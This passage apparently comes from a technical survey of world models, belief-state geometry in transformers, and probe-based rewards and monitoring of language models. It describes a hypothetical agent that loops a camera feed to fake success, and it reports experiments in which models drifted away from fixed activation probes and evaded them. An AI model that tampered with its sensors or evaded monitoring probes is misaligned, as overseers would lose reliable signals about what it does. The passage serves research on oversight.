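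A network that predicts one symbol at a time needs to track more than the next symbol's probabilities. For example, a process might repeat 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. For both observers, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5, but the symbol after that is 0 with probability 1 for the first observer and 0.25 for the second. A network that treated the two histories alike would therefore predict worse one step later.

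Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

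The finding extends to full-sized language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. The language models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. From then on, a linear map recovered the correct belief with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different belief, the predictions moved towards that belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. The researchers caution that the language models could be representing some other feature from which the belief can be worked out.

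Another follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), found that attention, which combines information from different positions in a transformer, carries out a partial and parallel form of Bayesian updating. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on ordinary-looking text that another model wrote while steered by a hidden variable. The trained model's activations contained a noisier version of an ideal observer's belief about that variable. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that act as well as observe, whose beliefs depend on their whole history of actions and observations, as in a POMDP.

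### What prediction leaves out

This literature often uses "belief state" in a weaker sense than POMDP theory does. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. By that definition, the state of a PSR is also a belief state. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) points out that a predictor can merge all histories that lead to the same distribution over futures.

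Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one. In their experiments, different beliefs give different predictions about the future, so a good predictor has to distinguish them. For the diamond agent, looping the camera gives the same predictions of future images as guarding and seeing the diamond. A network trained only to predict those images can therefore merge the two histories, as a PSR does.

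A transformer can look back at its whole input, so the activations at the position where the agent looped the camera may still record that action. But because the transformer can look back, accurate predictions don't show that any particular internal state is informative. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) calls a latent state "leaky" if the predictor can bypass it and read the history directly. The paper's remedy is to make all predictions pass through the latent state. This ensures that the state contains everything the predictions use, but it adds no information beyond what they need.

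Networks may also lose distinctions that do affect predictions, at least for a while. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that transformers tend to represent the parts of a process separately, and at first do so even when this loses information. Suppose a network receives an image of the diamond and stores two probabilities, about 0.001 that the diamond is gone and about 0.011 that the camera is looped. Both are correct under the earlier assumptions of a 0.9 chance that the diamond is present and an independent 0.01 chance that the camera is looped. But if the network treats these two probabilities as independent, it will calculate that the camera is probably working if the diamond is gone, when in fact the camera must be looped. Its forecast of the next image is off by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so training exerts little pressure to correct this.

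Richer training data can make it useful for a network to keep such distinctions, as inspections do in the diamond example. Language models learn from a great deal of text about things no camera recorded, which is one reason researchers look for such information in their activations.

### Predicting reward from a latent state

Training a network to predict a reward can also make it represent what the reward depends on. In the Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, a network compresses images and past actions into a latent state and predicts how that state will change. Output components called heads use the latent state to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The agent then learns actions that increase the predicted reward over sequences the network generates.

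DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans by searching through sequences of latent states. These states only have to support predictions of the reward, the total future reward, and the move a search would choose, so MuZero doesn't reconstruct images.

Suppose we train a reward head for the diamond agent in a simulator, with rewards based on the diamond's true position. The best prediction is 1 after guarding and seeing the diamond, and 0.5 after looping the camera. If the latent state merges these histories and both are equally common, the head's best prediction is 0.75 for both. This adds 0.0625 to its average squared error, and the network can remove that error only by representing the difference between the histories. Training on rewards can therefore make the latent state distinguish histories that training on images doesn't, much as the reward-predictive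 state representation adds expected reward to a PSR. But the head learns to predict whatever the reward measures, so rewarding images of the diamond would still produce an agent that loops the camera.

Dreamer and MuZero also differ in what information they are likely to have available if the owner's goal changes. The latent state in a system like MuZero only has to predict rewards and good moves, so it can drop anything that doesn't affect them. If the owner later wants the agent to protect the pedestal too, such a system may have no variable for the pedestal's condition. A system like Dreamer may have one if the condition is visible in the images.

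### Planning towards a goal in latent space

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, can plan without a reward head. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) belongs to this family. An encoder turns each image into a latent representation, and a predictor estimates how the representation will change when a robot acts. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), a recent successor, a user specifies the goal with an image. The system encodes that image once as *z*_g, and at each step it searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

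distance(*ẑ*, *z*_g)

Here *ẑ* is the predicted latent representation. Planning is fast because the system never generates an image. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

The latent representation has to carry information about the world. As *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) explains, an encoder that maps every image to the same point would make latent prediction perfect. Every plan would then appear to reach the goal. Designers prevent this by freezing a pretrained encoder, requiring the representations to spread out, or, as in that paper, aligning them with measured physical states.

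| System | What goes in | What the planner or policy scores | What ties the latent state to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Images and actions | Predicted rewards | Reconstructing images and predicting rewards |
| MuZero | Observations and actions | Predicted rewards and values | Predicting rewards, values and good moves |
| V-JEPA 2 and successors | Images, actions and a goal image | Distance to the goal's representation | Predicting representations of real images |

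In the diamond example, the goal would be an image of the diamond on its pedestal. An encoder that sees only the current image gives a looped image the same representation as a truthful one, so the distance to the goal is zero after looping. After guarding, the distance is zero only 90% of the time. The objective is therefore observation-based, although it scores latent representations. Aligning the representations with physical measurements doesn't help, because the encoder still gives identical images identical representations.

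Even without tampering, latent distance can be a poor guide to physical distance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compares the two for a robot arm, using representations of both predicted images and the images the robot actually received. Even with the actual images, latent distance tracked the arm's real distance from its goal less well for the competing models than for Slot-JEPA. Prediction errors therefore can't fully explain the failures, since the encoder also matters. Replacing V-JEPA 2.1's predictor with a better one also helped, raising its success rate from 35.2% to 58.3%.

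The goal image is a weak point. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) found that imperceptible changes to a goal image reduced a planner's success rate at pushing a block into place from 87% to 32%. The planner still worked as designed, but the altered image gave it the wrong target representation.

### Planners that exploit errors in the model

A planner that searches through a learned model can also find plans that succeed only in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with three released world models. One planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance to the goal, samples 300 more like them, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round.

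In a task that requires moving through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted better and better results. A longer search finds more plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two plans appeared in their real results, compared with 44% after 20 rounds.

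Tian and colleagues traced this failure to the training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The model learned both rates and still had a normal validation error, so an ordinary accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

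They could not reliably recognise the bad plans from the model's predictions, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked right. Their remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network to infer the agent's actions from the predicted states. It penalises a plan if the inferred actions, added up over each block of five steps, differ from the planned ones. The table shows some of the results, including some for a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). "Solved, then lost" is the share of problems solved by some earlier plan that the final plan fails.

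| World model, task and planner | Solved, then lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, two-jointed arm, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, moving a cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing a block, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |

Seven of the 13 combinations that Tian and colleagues tested lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The others lost at most 8%, and the check did not significantly improve their results. Frequent replanning also hides much of this loss, because the agent can recover from a bad plan. On the wall task, with replanning and each search stopped after ten rounds, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

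The check catches plans whose predicted states don't fit their actions. It would not stop a planner that tampered with its sensors, though these planners weren't doing that. If the diamond agent loops the camera feed, its model correctly predicts diamond images, and those predictions fit the action.

### Rewards read from a language model's activations

Language models don't usually have a latent state designed for planning, but developers can use a probe to turn their activations into a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by the open model Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled claims as supported or unsupported, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. During reinforcement learning, one set of probes flagged doubtful claims, Gemma retracted or corrected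 them, and other probes scored the results.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from the corrections, mostly because leaving them in the text made what the model wrote next more accurate. The model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

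The probes also judged corrections better than Gemma's written grades did. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 attempts gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using the written grades, so the activations contained information that the grades did not. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results. The researchers audited its labels by hand, but a consistent mistake by Gemini could still have affected both the reward and the evaluation.

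Other developers have used similar probes at very low cost. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward probe trained on about $2.43 worth of labels. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) uses a linear score on a model's activations to choose the best of several answers.

In *Features as Rewards*, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own representations therefore affect the reward only if they change the text it writes. The reward is a function of the text, so it is observation-based even though it is computed from a network's internal state. The reward function can't drift, but the trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues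 saw little sign of this. After training, the reward probes selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's.

### Training a model against its own activations

A probe that reads the activations of the model being trained comes closer to a belief-based objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this approach for harmful and dishonest answers. The training algorithm works backwards through the probe to find which changes to the model would improve the probe's score, rather than using the score as a reinforcement learning reward. It can therefore change the activations directly, whether or not the behaviour improves.

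When the researchers kept the probe fixed, it soon stopped detecting harmful answers, although the model continued to give them. For example, suppose a model represents harmless answers by the number −1 and harmful ones by 1, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training shifts both values down by 2, to −3 and −1, the probe flags nothing. The two kinds of answer are as easy to tell apart as before, but a threshold of 0 no longer separates them. The researchers observed this kind of shift in their models' activations.

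Updating the probe after every training step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations, worked much better and made harmful answers much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. A newly fitted probe could still detect both properties almost as well as in the original models.

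The probe identified what the model should avoid but did not specify a good answer. Many of the less harmful responses were garbled or changed the subject, and outright refusals were rare. The honest responses remained coherent. Detection was also less reliable on unfamiliar data. A dishonesty probe ranked examples almost perfectly on its own dataset but, even before the model was trained against it, scored only 0.73 on the test of lying under pressure, where guessing scores 0.5.

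An earlier experiment, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), also found that retraining a probe often restored its accuracy. In that experiment, preference training guided by a probe on the model's activations damaged the probe less than preference training guided by a separate classifier.

### Drift without any pressure on the probe

A probe can also become less accurate as a model trains, even when the probe plays no part in the training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They used a probe to decode which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to an item. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of that loss, with accuracy ending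 at 0.792. The other half could be due to the model losing information or storing it in a form that such a probe can't decode.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports faster drift, with probes falling to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. A linear realignment of the old and new activations, which needs no labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Realignment can't fix another failure the paper describes, in which even newly trained probes lose accuracy because the model no longer contains the information.

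Some training causes hardly any drift. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), models that had undergone only reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, and the old probes worked as well as before. The paper warns against treating this as evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since a probe that works on a barely changed model might still fail after a larger change.

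| Training | Probe left unchanged | Probe refitted or realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Against the probe itself (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*) | Stops flagging harmful answers | Detects them nearly as well as before |
| Reinforcement learning on code (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | Accuracy falls from 0.864 to 0.714 | Accuracy falls from 0.864 to 0.792 |
| 1,500 further steps (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*) | Accuracy falls nearly to chance | Original performance returns |

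Researchers disagree about whether regular refitting is safe. Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published in February 2026, argues that training tends to take the easiest path, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to evade as long as the intended behaviour is easier to learn than evasion. But Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe. Each update might block one form of evasion and leave training to find another, until simple probes can no longer detect the property. The 2026 experiments on harmful and dishonest answers didn't produce that result, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained a completely new probe after each step. Those runs lasted at most 50 training steps, so they are weak evidence about much longer training.

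Refitting also relies on the original labels. If these all come from scenes with a working camera, a probe for "diamond present" can track the image instead of the diamond, even after every refit.
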